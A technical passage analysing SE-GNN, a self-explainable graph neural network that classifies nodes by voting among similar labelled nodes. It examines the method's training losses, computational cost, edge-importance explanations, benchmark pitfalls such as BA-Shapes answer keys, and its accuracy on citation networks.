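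### When "most of the nearest nodes" is impossible

With 20 labelled papers per class, each class can have at most 20 nodes in the vote, whatever the value of $K$. This conflicts with Dai and Wang's sample explanation, in which a node belongs to a class because most of its $K$ nearest labelled nodes do.

| $K$ | Largest possible share of the retrieved nodes in one class | Share of Pubmed's 60 labelled papers retrieved | Fewest retrieved papers that any two Pubmed targets have in common |
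|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 80% | 42% | 0 |
| 40 | 50% | 67% | 20 |
| 50 | 40% | 83% | 40 |

Each topic has 20 labelled papers, so at $K = 50$, at least 30 of the retrieved papers must have a different topic from the predicted one. At $K = 40$, at most half can have the predicted topic. The sample explanation can be true only at $K = 25$, and at least five of the retrieved papers must have a different topic even if the model ranks everything perfectly. The same limits apply to Cora, which also has 20 labelled papers per topic, but probably not to Citeseer.

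The predictions can still be right, because the model only needs one class to have more weight than each of the others, and SE-GNN was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network on Pubmed. But at $K = 50$ the vote includes all but ten of Pubmed's labelled papers, so the prediction depends largely on which ten resemble the target least. If all ten come from one topic, the other two topics tie at 20 votes each, and the small differences in weight decide between them.

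Such an explanation gives the reader a list of 50 papers, most of them on the wrong topic. At least 40 of the 50 also appear on the list for any other target, so the list explains little about why the model put this particular paper in its class. Papernot and McDaniel's image classifier used 75 nearest examples, but it chose them from tens of thousands of training images.

Showing only the top of the list makes it readable, but the nodes shown are then only part of the basis for the prediction. With $K = 50$ and equal weights, the first five nodes hold 10% of the vote. Under cosine similarity and $\tau = 1$, they can never hold more than 45%, so the other 45 nodes could always outvote them. Dai and Wang also look only at the top of the list in their evaluation, measuring how often the first $k$ retrieved nodes share the target's class for $k$ up to 8.

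It would be better to use fewer nodes in the vote or concentrate the weight on fewer of them. With $K = 5$, the nodes shown would be the ones that decided the prediction. Dai and Wang did not report trying any value below 25. Lowering the temperature would have a similar effect, and a designer could do this after training without changing which nodes the model retrieves. A class could then have most of the weight even without having most of the nodes. GraphNNK, a later method, gives many of the candidates a weight of exactly zero.

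Small values of $K$ also make the prediction more sensitive to the cut-off after the $K$-th node. A node just below the cut-off gets no vote, even if it is almost as similar as the last node admitted. At $\tau = 1$ the last node admitted has nearly as much weight as the first, so swapping it for another can move about 4% of the vote at $K = 25$ and about 20% at $K = 5$. Lowering the temperature reduces this effect because the last node then has less weight.

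This may be what Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) meant in *SES* when they called the search for nearest labelled nodes unstable. Their own self-explainable model, SES, learns weights for edges and features and retrieves nothing. The computation itself also causes variation. Dai warns in the public code for *SE-GNN* that results differ between runs even with every random seed fixed, because of how graphics processors carry out the calculations. Four reference runs on Citeseer range from 72.9% to 74.9% accuracy. If accuracy varies by two points, the retrieved lists must also change for at least some papers, but nobody has reported by how much.

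### Why training does not use the vote directly

The natural way to train such a model is leave-one-out. Training hides a labelled node's label, retrieves its $K$ nearest nodes among the other labelled nodes, combines their votes, and adjusts the encoder to raise the correct class's share of the vote.

Dai and Wang reject this for two reasons. Only the retrieved nodes affect the loss, and these already resemble the target, so the encoder is trained on few nodes that it should place far from the target. Finding the $K$ nearest nodes at every training step also takes a lot of computation when there are many labelled nodes.

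The first reason is weaker for Pubmed, where $K = 50$ and leave-one-out would involve 50 of the 59 other labelled papers, which is plenty of variety. Dai and Wang do not mention another problem. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's share of the vote. If none of the retrieved nodes belongs to the correct class, the share is zero and the loss is infinite. The loss also can't guide the encoder to move nodes of the correct class closer, because they are outside the vote. This could well happen early in training, with $K = 25$ and seven classes.

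### Training on sampled nodes

SE-GNN's classification loss fixes the membership of the vote in advance. For each labelled node $v_t$, treated as a target, the procedure is as follows. It draws $N$ other labelled nodes of the same class at random, where $N$ is larger than $K$, and keeps the $K$ most similar ones as positives, $\tilde{\mathcal{K}}_t$. It also draws 20 labelled nodes from other classes as negatives, $\mathcal{V}_n^t$. The loss for this one target is

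$$\ell_t = -\ln \frac{A_t}{A_t + B_t}, \qquad A_t = \sum_{i \in \tilde{\mathcal{K}}_t} e^{s_i/\tau}, \qquad B_t = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{V}_n^t} e^{s_j/\tau}$$

where $s_i$ is again the overall similarity between the target and node $i$. The classification loss $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the average of $\ell_t$ over all the labelled nodes.

The fraction is the share of the vote the correct class would get if only the positives and negatives voted. It is never zero, because there is always at least one positive. Reducing the loss raises the target's similarity to the positives and lowers its similarity to the negatives.

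If the target in the constructed example were a training node of class X, nodes $a$ and $b$ would be its positives, and $c$ and $d$ its negatives. At $\tau = 1$ the four exponentials are 2.12, 1.92, 1.82 and 1.22, so the fraction is 4.03 / 7.08 = 0.57 and the loss is 0.56.

The temperature also matters because the force pushing a negative away is proportional to its exponential term. At $\tau = 1$, node $c$, which is a real competitor to $b$, is pushed only 1.5 times as hard as $d$, which would not be retrieved at $K = 3$ anyway. At $\tau = 0.1$, it would be pushed 55 times as hard. Much of the training effort at $\tau = 1$ therefore goes into separating nodes that are already well apart.

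Keeping only the most similar positives is sensible because a topic may contain several different groups of papers. For example, a theoretical paper on reinforcement learning may not resemble one on robot control. If the loss pulls each paper only towards the papers most similar to it, the groups can stay distinct, and the retrieved papers can then show more than a shared topic.

On Cora and Pubmed, however, this step can't work as described. Each labelled paper has only 19 other labelled papers on its topic, but the step requires more than $K$, and the smallest $K$ that Dai and Wang considered is 25. They don't explain how they handled this. They may have drawn some papers more than once, or used fewer positives during training. If they used all 19, the loss would pull every paper towards its whole class, and so encourage the collapse within classes that makes the choice of retrieved papers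 arbitrary.

Training uses the target's class to pick the voters. At test time the class is unknown, so the model ranks the entire labelled set and takes the top $K$. The wrong-class nodes in the real vote are therefore the most similar ones available, whereas the negatives in training are drawn at random. On Cora, each training step samples 20 of the 120 labelled papers from other topics for each target, so any particular wrong-class paper that closely resembles the target appears in one step out of six on average. All of these similar papers will appear over hundreds of steps, but the loss doesn't single them out or account for the cut-off at rank $K$. It could fall steadily while a few of them remain at the top of the ranking.

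### The contrastive losses

The classification loss trains the encoder through labelled nodes and their local graphs, so Dai and Wang worry that the learned similarities may not carry over to unlabelled nodes. The labels also supervise only the overall similarity, so the model gets no separate training signal for which nodes are alike or which edges should match. To fill these gaps, SE-GNN adds contrastive learning, which needs no labels and trains the model to match two altered versions of the same item among many other items.

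To alter the graph, Dai and Wang hide 20% of the feature values and replace 10% of the edges with random ones. These are standard techniques, called attribute masking and edge perturbation. The encoder then computes embeddings for the altered versions, or views. For a single node $v_i$, the node loss is

$$-\ln \frac{e^{p_i/\tau}}{e^{p_i/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{Q} e^{q_{ij}/\tau}}, \qquad p_i = \mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{h}_i, \mathbf{h}'_i), \qquad q_{ij} = \mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{h}_i, \mathbf{g}_j)$$

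Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the node's embedding in one view, and the positive $\mathbf{h}'_i$ is its embedding in the other. The negatives $\mathbf{g}_j$ are the embeddings of $Q = 100$ other nodes. Averaging over a batch of nodes gives $\mathcal{L}_n$. The edge loss $\mathcal{L}_e$ has exactly the same form, with edge embeddings in place of node embeddings. The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_c + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_n + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_e$$

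where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two contrastive terms.

Dai and Wang say the loss gives similar nodes similar embeddings. It does this indirectly, since it pulls a node only towards an altered copy of itself. If two papers differ by only a few words and a citation or two, an encoder that ignores such changes will place them close together.

The contrastive loss pushes all other pairs apart, including pairs with the same class, since it doesn't use labels. On Pubmed, which has three topics, roughly a third of the hundred negatives will share the node's topic. The contrastive and classification losses therefore work against each other, which is probably good for explanation by similar nodes. The classification loss alone would allow every paper on a topic to have the same embedding, but the contrastive loss penalises this because it would make a paper indistinguishable from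 the rest of its topic.

The edge loss also trains the encoder specifically to distinguish between papers cited by the same paper. An edge's embedding is the average of the embeddings at its two ends, so two citations made by the same paper have half their content in common and differ only in the cited paper. If the encoder couldn't tell the cited papers apart, any of a paper's citations would match as well as any other.

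With cosine similarity and a temperature of 1, the contrastive losses can never get close to zero. If an encoder gave every node the same embedding, the node loss would be the logarithm of 101, which is 4.62. If it gave the positive a similarity of 1 and all hundred negatives −1, which it couldn't do for every node at once, the loss would still be 2.68. Spreading the embeddings further can always lower the loss, so the size of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ matters a good deal.

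### What each part of the training contributes

Dai and Wang tested this on Pubmed and Syn-Cora by removing from the objective the contrastive loss on nodes ($\alpha = 0$), the one on edges ($\beta = 0$), or both. The full model did much better than the variants missing only one of these losses, so each loss seems to contribute something the other doesn't.

In Syn-Cora, an artificial graph, a correct match pairs an edge with its noisy copy. The edge loss trains the encoder on nearly the same task, with masked features and replaced edges as the noise. A large gain on Syn-Cora is therefore expected, and it doesn't establish that the edge loss improves matching between papers that are similar for other reasons. Pubmed is the more natural test, but it doesn't record which edges should match, so only accuracy and retrieval can be measured there.

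Dai and Wang also varied $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on Pubmed by factors of ten, starting from 0.0001. They measured accuracy and precision at five, the share of the five most similar labelled nodes that belong to the target's true class. As either setting increased, both measures rose and then fell, with generally good results between 0.001 and 0.01. They attribute this to a weak contrastive term guiding the similarities too little and a strong one outweighing the other terms. This fits the conflict between the losses, because a strong node loss pushes papers on the same topic apart until they no longer form a cluster.

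Dai and Wang tuned their settings for accuracy alone, but precision at five conveniently peaked in about the same range. The two measures agree partly because both depend on the class labels of the nearest nodes. A setting could do well on both and still retrieve papers that share little with the target beyond its topic.

The ablations leave several design choices untested. No variant replaces the sampled loss with leave-one-out, so the argument against leave-one-out has no experimental support. Dai and Wang also give no results for other temperatures or for the individual values of $K$. These choices affect the explanation at least as much as $\alpha$ and $\beta$ do.

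### The cost of comparing edges

Almost all the work of classifying a node goes into matching edges. With embeddings of $d$ entries, the cost for one target is approximately proportional to

$$d \cdot |E_t| \cdot \sum_{v_l \in \mathcal{V}_L} |E_l|$$

where $|E_t|$ and $|E_l|$ are the numbers of edges in the local graphs of the target and the labelled node. For the 224,000 comparisons in the earlier Cora example, with $d = 64$, this comes to about 14 million multiplications per paper, which is very little for a modern processor.

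SE-GNN is reasonably quick for an explanation method on Cora. Huang and colleagues measured how long each method took to explain every node: 4.3 seconds for their own SES, 1 minute 13 seconds for PGExplainer, 1 minute 32 seconds for SE-GNN and 9 minutes 50 seconds for GNNExplainer. The times for SES and SE-GNN, which are self-explainable, include training, while those for PGExplainer and GNNExplainer exclude training the network they explain.

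SE-GNN needs more computation on larger and denser graphs, because the number of comparisons grows with the number of labelled nodes and roughly with the square of the size of the local graphs. Huang and colleagues report no SE-GNN accuracy for two of their four real datasets, saying only that the model is not suitable for them. One is PolBlogs, a network of 1,490 political blogs with 19,025 links, where the blogs within two links of a given blog can make up a large part of the graph. The other is a network of 18,333 computer scientists linked by joint papers. Huang and colleagues used 60% of the nodes, about 11,000 researchers, for training. If each researcher's local graph had 200 edges, classifying one researcher would take 200 × 200 × 11,000 = 440 million comparisons, nearly 2,000 times as many as in the Cora example. Memory is the likely obstacle, since Huang and colleagues also remark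 that SE-GNN needs a lot of it.

They estimate that SE-GNN's computation grows with the cube of the number of nodes, and SES's with the square. The SE-GNN estimate seems too high for sparse graphs. The sampled loss compares each training target with a fixed number of nodes, so if local graphs stay about the same size as the graph grows, the computation per training step grows only in proportion to the number of labelled nodes. Classifying all the unlabelled nodes takes more computation, because each one must be compared with every labelled node. If the labelled share stays constant, that computation grows with the square of the number of nodes.

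Dai and Wang reduce the computation needed for training but search the full labelled set at test time. Several methods could reduce the computation needed for that search, and two of them would not change the result.

The first is to compute the similarity of each pair of edges once and store it. This similarity depends only on the edges' embeddings, not on which target is being classified, and neighbouring local graphs share many edges. Cora has 5,429 edges and so about 29 million pairs. Computing each of these once would replace the roughly 575 million comparisons needed to classify all the unlabelled papers separately, although the program would still have to look up the best match for each edge. Storing the similarities takes about 120 megabytes for Cora, at four bytes per number, and nearly 8 gigabytes for Pubmed, which has 44,338 edges, so larger graphs would soon exceed the available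 memory.

The second is to skip labelled nodes that cannot be among the $K$ nearest. Node similarity takes only one comparison per labelled node. Structure similarity can't exceed 1 if it is an average of cosines, so the overall similarity is at most $\lambda s^n + (1 - \lambda)$. A program can score the labelled nodes in descending order of node similarity and stop as soon as this upper limit falls below the $K$-th best score so far. In the constructed example with $K = 2$, it would score $a$, $c$ and $b$ in full, after which the second-best score is 0.65. Node $d$ has a node similarity of 0.2, so its overall similarity can't exceed 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.60, and the program can stop without matching its edges.

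With thousands of labelled nodes, a program could match edges only for a fixed shortlist, such as the 200 nodes with the highest node similarity. This is faster than the exact cut-off, but it can miss labelled nodes whose surroundings match the target's well even though their own features do not, which structure similarity is meant to find. Both the shortlist and the exact cut-off save the most time when $K$ is small compared with the number of labelled nodes. With $K = 50$ on Pubmed, they could skip at most ten of the 60 labelled papers.

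## Building an explanation subgraph from edge importance

With 40 edges around the target and 25 retrieved nodes, edge matching produces 1,000 pairs, too many to read. Dai and Wang condense them into a small subgraph around the target, the kind of explanation that GNNExplainer gives. They reason that if an edge is crucial, the local graphs of the nearest labelled nodes should contain similar edges.

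### Averaging the matches

Let $r_i(e)$ be the similarity between a target edge $e$ and its best match around the $i$-th retrieved node. The importance of the edge is the average over all $K$ retrieved nodes:

$$I(e) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} r_i(e)$$

The explanation subgraph consists of the edges whose importance passes a threshold. Building it takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already calculated every $r_i(e)$ while scoring structure similarity.

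In the constructed example with $K = 3$, the retrieved nodes are $a$, $b$ and $c$. Edge $e_1$ has an importance of (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.733, $e_2$ has 0.667 and $e_3$ has 0.300. A threshold of 0.5 keeps $e_1$ and $e_2$, and a threshold of 0.7 keeps only $e_1$.

The formula does not use the classes of the retrieved nodes. Node $c$ is not in the predicted class X, yet its match for $e_1$ counts as much as the match around $a$. If $b$ belonged to class Y, the model would predict Y instead of X, but all three importances, and therefore the explanation subgraph, would stay the same.

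The vote weights are missing too, so at $\tau = 0.1$ node $a$ contributes only a third of each average despite having 63% of the vote. Node similarity, which makes up half of the overall score, is also missing.

This matters most when $K$ is large compared with the number of labelled nodes. With $K = 50$ on Pubmed, most of the terms in each average come from papers outside the predicted topic. The importance of an edge also hardly depends on the target paper, because the edge's best match around a given labelled paper is the same for every target, and any two targets share at least 40 of their 50 retrieved papers. If no similarities are negative, the importance of an edge near two targets differs between them by at most 0.2, even if the model assigns the two papers to different topics.

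### Removing one edge at a time

Deleting an edge directly tests whether a prediction depends on it. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey et al., 2025) describes a simple baseline called occlusion, which scores each edge by the output with the edge minus the output without it.

We can do this calculation for the constructed example if the embeddings stay fixed. Without $e_1$, the structure similarity of $a$ is (0.8 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.45, and its overall similarity falls from 0.75 to 0.675. Nodes $b$ and $c$ fall to 0.625 and 0.575. Class X's share of the vote at $\tau = 1$ falls from 0.689 to 0.683. The table gives the results for all three edges and also covers a second way of removing them.

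| Edge | Importance | Share of X after deleting the edge | Change | Share of X after setting its matches to zero | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | 0.733 | 0.683 | −0.006 | 0.676 | −0.013 |
| $e_2$ | 0.667 | 0.672 | −0.016 | 0.669 | −0.020 |
| $e_3$ | 0.300 | 0.710 | +0.021 | 0.694 | +0.006 |

Ranking the edges by the size of the effect of deleting them exactly reverses their order of importance. Deleting the least important edge, $e_3$, has the largest effect, and that edge counted against the predicted class. Nodes $a$ and $b$ match $e_3$ worse than they match the other edges, so deleting it raises their structure similarity to 0.85. For $c$, the match with $e_3$ equals the average, so its score does not change.

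The exact reversal depends on how an edge is removed. Deleting $e_3$ also changes the average from three edges to two, which gives the remaining edges more weight. One could instead set the edge's matches to zero and still divide by three, which makes the order of effect $e_2$, $e_1$, $e_3$. In both calculations, $e_2$ matters more than $e_1$, and $e_3$ counts against class X.

The same ambiguity affects graph networks in general. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, distinguish deleting an edge, which changes the normalisation at its ends, from blocking only the message it carries. They built edge rankings with each kind of removal and tested each ranking with both kinds. In nine of eleven combinations of dataset and network, each ranking did better under the kind of removal used to build it. Researchers reporting a deletion score therefore need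 to state which kind of removal they used.

The vote formula shows why importance and effect differ. For a small change, setting the matches of edge $e$ to zero lowers the share of the predicted class by about

$$\frac{(1-\lambda)\,P\,(1-P)}{\tau\,|E_t|}\,\big(\bar r_{\text{for}}(e) - \bar r_{\text{against}}(e)\big)$$

where $P$ is the share of the predicted class. The two averages weight each retrieved node by its vote: $\bar r_{\text{for}}$ covers the nodes in the predicted class and $\bar r_{\text{against}}$ covers the rest. The averages are 0.85 and 0.50 for $e_1$, 0.85 and 0.30 for $e_2$, and 0.24 and 0.40 for $e_3$. The vote responds to the difference between the two groups, whereas importance averages over both. An edge that has a perfect match around every labelled node gets the highest possible importance, but it adds the same amount to every score and so contributes nothing to the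 choice of class. Importance measures how common a pattern is among the retrieved nodes, not how much the prediction depends on it.

The difference itself would be a better score for this purpose, and it needs only the labels and weights the model already has. It would rank $e_2$ first and give $e_3$ a negative value.

The formula also limits each edge's influence on the vote. With 40 edges, $\lambda = 0.5$, $\tau = 1$ and no negative similarities, zeroing one edge's matches changes the vote by at most about 0.3 percentage points. An edge's influence can exceed this if removing the edge moves a labelled node across the cut-off at rank $K$.

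Removing edges one at a time can miss their joint effects. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a nitro group in a molecule, whose bonds together contribute far more than the sum of their separate contributions. In SE-GNN, the edges' contributions to structure similarity add up if the embeddings are fixed, so removing edges one at a time misses less. In the constructed example, deleting both $e_1$ and $e_2$ still leaves class X with 0.644 of the vote, and no other combination of deletions changes the winner. The prediction depends on which three labelled nodes the model retrieves, and here it retrieves the same three whichever edges are deleted.

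In the real model, deleting an edge would also change the embeddings of nearby nodes through the graph convolution. It could also leave some nodes more than two steps from the target, which would remove more edges from the local graph. These effects could be larger than the ones calculated here. Dai and Wang did not run a deletion test.

### Where to set the threshold

Dai and Wang do not give a value for the threshold or a rule for choosing one. A threshold of 0.5 has no fixed meaning, because training determines how high the similarities are in general. In a dense graph, where the best matches tend to have high similarity, every edge might score above 0.8, and a threshold of 0.5 would keep the entire local graph. The size of the subgraph would also vary between targets. Some of that variation is useful, since an empty subgraph would correctly indicate that the retrieved nodes' surroundings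 look nothing like the target's.

GNNExplainer makes the choice of cut-off less important by adjusting the edge weights during optimisation. As He and colleagues explain, most implementations penalise the total of the edge weights, which keeps the subgraph small, and their entropy, which is highest for weights of 0.5. The entropy penalty pushes each weight towards 0 or 1, so a wide range of cut-offs should select about the same edges. Someone still has to choose the strength of both penalties. SE-GNN's importances are averages of similarities, and nothing in its training pushes them to the extremes.

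A threshold can also adapt to each graph. SeeExplainer, the method of Chen, Xia and colleagues, calculates the average drop in the network's output from removing one edge, then keeps every edge or group of nodes whose removal causes a larger drop. In SE-GNN, the equivalent threshold would be the average importance of the target's edges, which equals the average structure similarity of the retrieved nodes. In the constructed example, this average is 0.567, which keeps $e_1$ and $e_2$. This removes the problem of scale, but unless all edges are equally important, some are above average, so the subgraph will contain edges even if none has a good match.

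Keeping the $k$ highest-scoring edges makes the explanation's size predictable, but includes $k$ edges even when fewer are relevant. Benchmarks can hide the difficulty of choosing $k$. For instance, *B-cos GNNs* (2026) compares a model's top five nodes with a planted pattern that has exactly five nodes. This is a reasonable way to compare rankings, but in a real citation network nobody knows the right number in advance.

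The model's behaviour can also determine the subgraph's size. In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) remove up to 100 edges, in order of score, until the prediction changes, and report how many it took. They use this number to judge explanations, but it could also serve as a cut-off. This cut-off would fail in the constructed example, where the prediction never changes.

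### Disconnected pieces

Thresholding keeps or removes each edge separately, so the resulting subgraph may be disconnected or may not even include the target. Suppose $e_3$ joins the target to an adjacent paper, and $e_2$ joins that paper to one further out. A threshold of 0.5 removes $e_3$ and keeps $e_2$, which is then disconnected from the target unless another path remains.

The disconnection doesn't affect SE-GNN's own calculation, because structure similarity treats the local graph as an unordered set of edges. But a reader will want to know how a detached citation relates to the target paper. *SliceGX* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) requires every explanation to be connected, and distinguishes the nodes that explain the output from connector nodes, which only lie on a path to the target. SE-GNN could do the same by restoring $e_3$ and drawing it in a different style, so that the reader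 doesn't mistake it for a well-matched edge.

SliceGX also requires the subgraph to pass at least one of two tests. Either the model must make the same prediction from the subgraph alone, or its prediction must change when the subgraph's edges are removed. In the constructed example, the subgraph of $e_1$ and $e_2$ passes the first test, as any choice of edges would, because the model still predicts class X, with 0.710. It fails the second because the model also predicts class X, with 0.644, after the two edges are removed.

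### The BA-Shapes test

Dai and Wang tested edge importance directly only on BA-Shapes, which they built following the setting of Ying and colleagues. The graph has 700 nodes. Of these, 300 form a Barabási–Albert base graph, a random graph in which a few nodes have very many links. The other 400 form 80 "houses" attached to the base. Each house has five nodes and six edges, arranged as a square with a triangular roof. Dai and Wang also added random edges as noise. Nodes in the base graph belong to one class, and nodes at the top, middle and bottom of a house belong to three others. For a node in a house, they treat the edges of that house as the correct explanation.

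The measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen house edge ranks above a randomly chosen non-house edge. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one about 50%. Over five runs, SE-GNN averaged 98.1% (standard deviation 0.5 points), PGExplainer 98.7% (2.1 points) and GNNExplainer 95.6% (3.7 points).

This is a good result for a model that Dai and Wang did not design to extract subgraphs, and it varied less between runs than the others did. But the averages differ too little, given the variation, to rank the three methods. Four reference runs that Dai lists with the public code scored slightly lower, between 97.3% and 97.8%. Scores for the same method also differ between studies. *Preserve, Promote, or Attack?* (2021) reports 92.5% for GNNExplainer on BA-Shapes, and 88.2% for using the gradient of the output with respect to each edge. When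 such a simple method scores that high, better methods have little room to differ.

AUC depends only on the order of the edges, so the test did not involve a threshold or an explanation subgraph. The AUC can be high even when the subgraph is useless. Suppose a local graph contains the six house edges and 300 others, and six of the others rank above the whole house. Each house edge ranks above the remaining 294, so the AUC is 98%, but the top six edges include none of the house. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) lists both evaluation metrics and the final presentation of the explanation among the common pitfalls.

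BA-Shapes is also unusually favourable to SE-GNN's definition of importance. The house appears 80 times, so a house edge has near-copies around every labelled node in the same position of another house, while edges in the random base graph have no such systematic copies. The pattern that is common among similar nodes can differ from the pattern that defines the classes, as the deletion example shows, but in BA-Shapes they are the same by construction. A good score on BA-Shapes therefore can't show which of the two the importance measures.

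Having many labels also helps. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026), which still uses BA-Shapes, trains on 560 of the 700 nodes. About 64 of the 80 roof tops then have labels, enough to fill every place in the vote even at $K = 50$. The importances would then come entirely from nodes of the right class, which is impossible on Pubmed with the same $K$.

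### Planted patterns as an answer key

A larger concern is that the house may not be the correct explanation. The features that Dai and Wang supplied, the numbers of links and triangles at each node, nearly determine a node's position in the house. Apart from extra links, the top node has two links and one triangle, a middle node has three links and one triangle, and a bottom node has two links and no triangle. A model could therefore classify many nodes from their own features, without using the rest of the house. A faithful explanation would then identify those features, but it would be scored as wrong because the house is treated as the correct answer.

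Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, argued generally against comparing explanations to ground truth. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises their objections as three pitfalls. First, a network may use only evidence for one class and predict the other by default, so a faithful explainer could not find the default class's pattern. Second, a trivial method, such as picking the nodes closest to the target, may score well without reflecting how the network makes its predictions. Third, if the network performs poorly, a bad score may be due to the network rather than the explainer.

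SE-GNN largely avoids the problem of a default class, because it can predict a class only if it retrieves labelled nodes of that class. The concern about trivial methods still applies. Nodes in the base graph of BA-Shapes have about ten links each, while nodes in a house have two or three, so ranking edges by how few links their endpoints have would probably put most house edges near the top without any model.

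Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, showed that networks can solve planted-pattern tasks in unintended ways. They trained three kinds of graph network on four artificial datasets for classifying whole graphs, and all reached 100% accuracy. In three of the datasets, the average number of links per node was enough to separate the classes. On one of these, where each graph contains either a house or a ring of five nodes, they applied the same explainer, Integrated Gradients, to each network. Scored against the planted pattern, the explanations had an AUC of 1.0 for GIN and 0.776 for GESN. Scored against a second answer key, which marked the nodes with more than three links, GIN dropped to 0.412 and GESN rose to 1.0. GESN had learned the rule behind the second key, so its low score on the first was due to the choice of key.

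*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) compared scores from answer keys with scores based on whether an explanation is necessary and sufficient for the network's prediction. The two kinds of score were strongly correlated on BA-Shapes and two other datasets, so the planted house may be a fair guide when comparing explainers of ordinary graph networks. This may not hold for SE-GNN, which classifies differently and received features that reveal much of the answer.

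Researchers have responded by improving the artificial graphs and by doing without answer keys. Faber and colleagues proposed three replacement datasets, which the code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* calls infection, community and saturation. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) provides a generator, ShapeGGen, that plants patterns and controls how similar linked nodes are. Its answer key is still the parts of the planted patterns within the network's reach, so it records what the network could have used rather than what it did use.

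Nerini and colleagues argue that an explanation should reflect the model's behaviour even where this differs from the intended pattern, so they do not compare explanations with the key. To compute their "pertinence" score, they remove edges in the order the explanation gives and count how often the output falls faster than it does when edges are removed in random order. Across ten tasks and eight explainers, they found that several widely used methods gave consistent explanations but scored very poorly on pertinence. The test would suit SE-GNN because it needs no planted pattern and could run on Cora or Pubmed. In the constructed example, removing the top-ranked edge first lowers the share of class X by 0.006, while removing $e_2$ first, as a random order might, would lower it by 0.016.

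## Tests of accuracy, retrieval and usefulness to people

Dai and Wang tested SE-GNN on small citation networks, where it predicted topics about as well as an ordinary graph network. People also judged the nodes it retrieved to be more similar to the target than those retrieved by simpler nearest-neighbour models. The best evidence on whether such explanations help people make better decisions comes from images, not graphs.

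### Accuracy on citation networks

Dai and Wang compared SE-GNN with seven other models and averaged five runs of each. Four of these only classify nodes. GCN is Kipf and Welling's network, and GIN is a variant that passes the combined messages through a small perceptron. SuperGAT learns how much weight to give each edge, with edge prediction as an extra training task. Pro-GNN is designed to recover a clean graph from a noisy one during training. The other three, MLP-K, GCN-K and GIN-K, each take a nearest-neighbour vote on the embeddings of an ordinary trained network.

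| Model | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 80.8 | 71.9 | 78.4 |
| GIN | 80.5 | 72.5 | 78.9 |
| SuperGAT | 82.4 | 73.6 | 79.2 |
| Pro-GNN | 79.1 | 73.3 | 79.4 |
| MLP-K | 53.9 | 61.6 | 73.2 |
| GCN-K | 78.8 | 71.4 | 77.4 |
| GIN-K | 78.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 |
| SE-GNN | 80.4 | 73.8 | 80.0 |

SE-GNN came first on Citeseer and Pubmed. On Cora it was slightly behind GCN and GIN and two points behind SuperGAT, so Dai and Wang's remark that it outperforms GCN and GIN holds for two of the three datasets.

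Most of these margins are small. Pubmed's standard test set has 1,000 papers, so SE-GNN's lead of 1.6 points over GCN amounts to 16 papers. With an accuracy near 80%, drawing a different 1,000 test papers would typically move the result by about 1.3 points. The standard deviations over five runs leave this out, because every run uses the same test papers. (The gap between two models is somewhat steadier than either accuracy, since they tend to fail on the same papers.)

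Replacing the final layer of GCN with a vote, as GCN-K does, lowered accuracy by 2.0 points on Cora, 0.5 on Citeseer and 1.0 on Pubmed. SE-GNN also votes, but it beat GCN-K by 1.6, 2.4 and 2.6 points, so a model can classify by nearest labelled nodes without losing accuracy. Dai and Wang attribute the improvement over GCN-K to better use of the labels and to contrastive learning, which draws on the unlabelled papers. GCN-K had no contrastive training, so the comparison doesn't show how much the separate similarity scores contributed.

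The code that Dai released comes with four reference runs per dataset. They average 80.3% on Cora and 79.8% on Pubmed, close to the published figures, but their standard deviation is higher, at about 0.7 points on both datasets against 0.3 and 0.2 in the original results. Dai and Wang reran SE-GNN as a baseline for a later model in *Towards Prototype-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Network* (2022), and got 80.3% on Cora and 79.2% on Pubmed, again with a standard deviation of 0.7. The lower Pubmed result halves SE-GNN's lead over GCN on that dataset to 0.8 points.

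### Reruns by other researchers

Huang and colleagues used 60% of the nodes for training, which gives Cora about 1,600 labelled papers instead of 140. SE-GNN reached 84.4% accuracy on Cora and 76.1% on Citeseer, compared with 86.8% and 75.5% for GCN. Their own model, SES, reached 90.6% and 78.7%. If anything, the extra labels helped GCN more than SE-GNN on Cora, even though they gave SE-GNN more papers to choose from as nearest neighbours, but GCN's runs varied by three points.

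They also scored explanation subgraphs on four artificial graphs with planted patterns. SE-GNN did well on BA-Shapes, as it had in Dai and Wang's experiments, but badly on the other three.

| Dataset | Gradient | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | SE-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 88.2 | 92.5 | 96.3 | 97.3 |
| BA-Community | 75.0 | 83.6 | 94.5 | 77.2 |
| Tree-Cycle | 90.5 | 94.8 | 98.7 | 62.3 |
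| Tree-Grid | 61.2 | 87.5 | 90.7 | 50.5 |

The figures are AUCs in percent, so 50.5 on Tree-Grid is no better than a random ordering of the edges. Huang and colleagues don't explain the drop, but it fits the view that edge importance measures how common a pattern is. Only the houses recur in BA-Shapes, whereas Tree-Cycle and Tree-Grid are built on a balanced binary tree whose branches look much alike, so the tree edges match as well as the planted ones.

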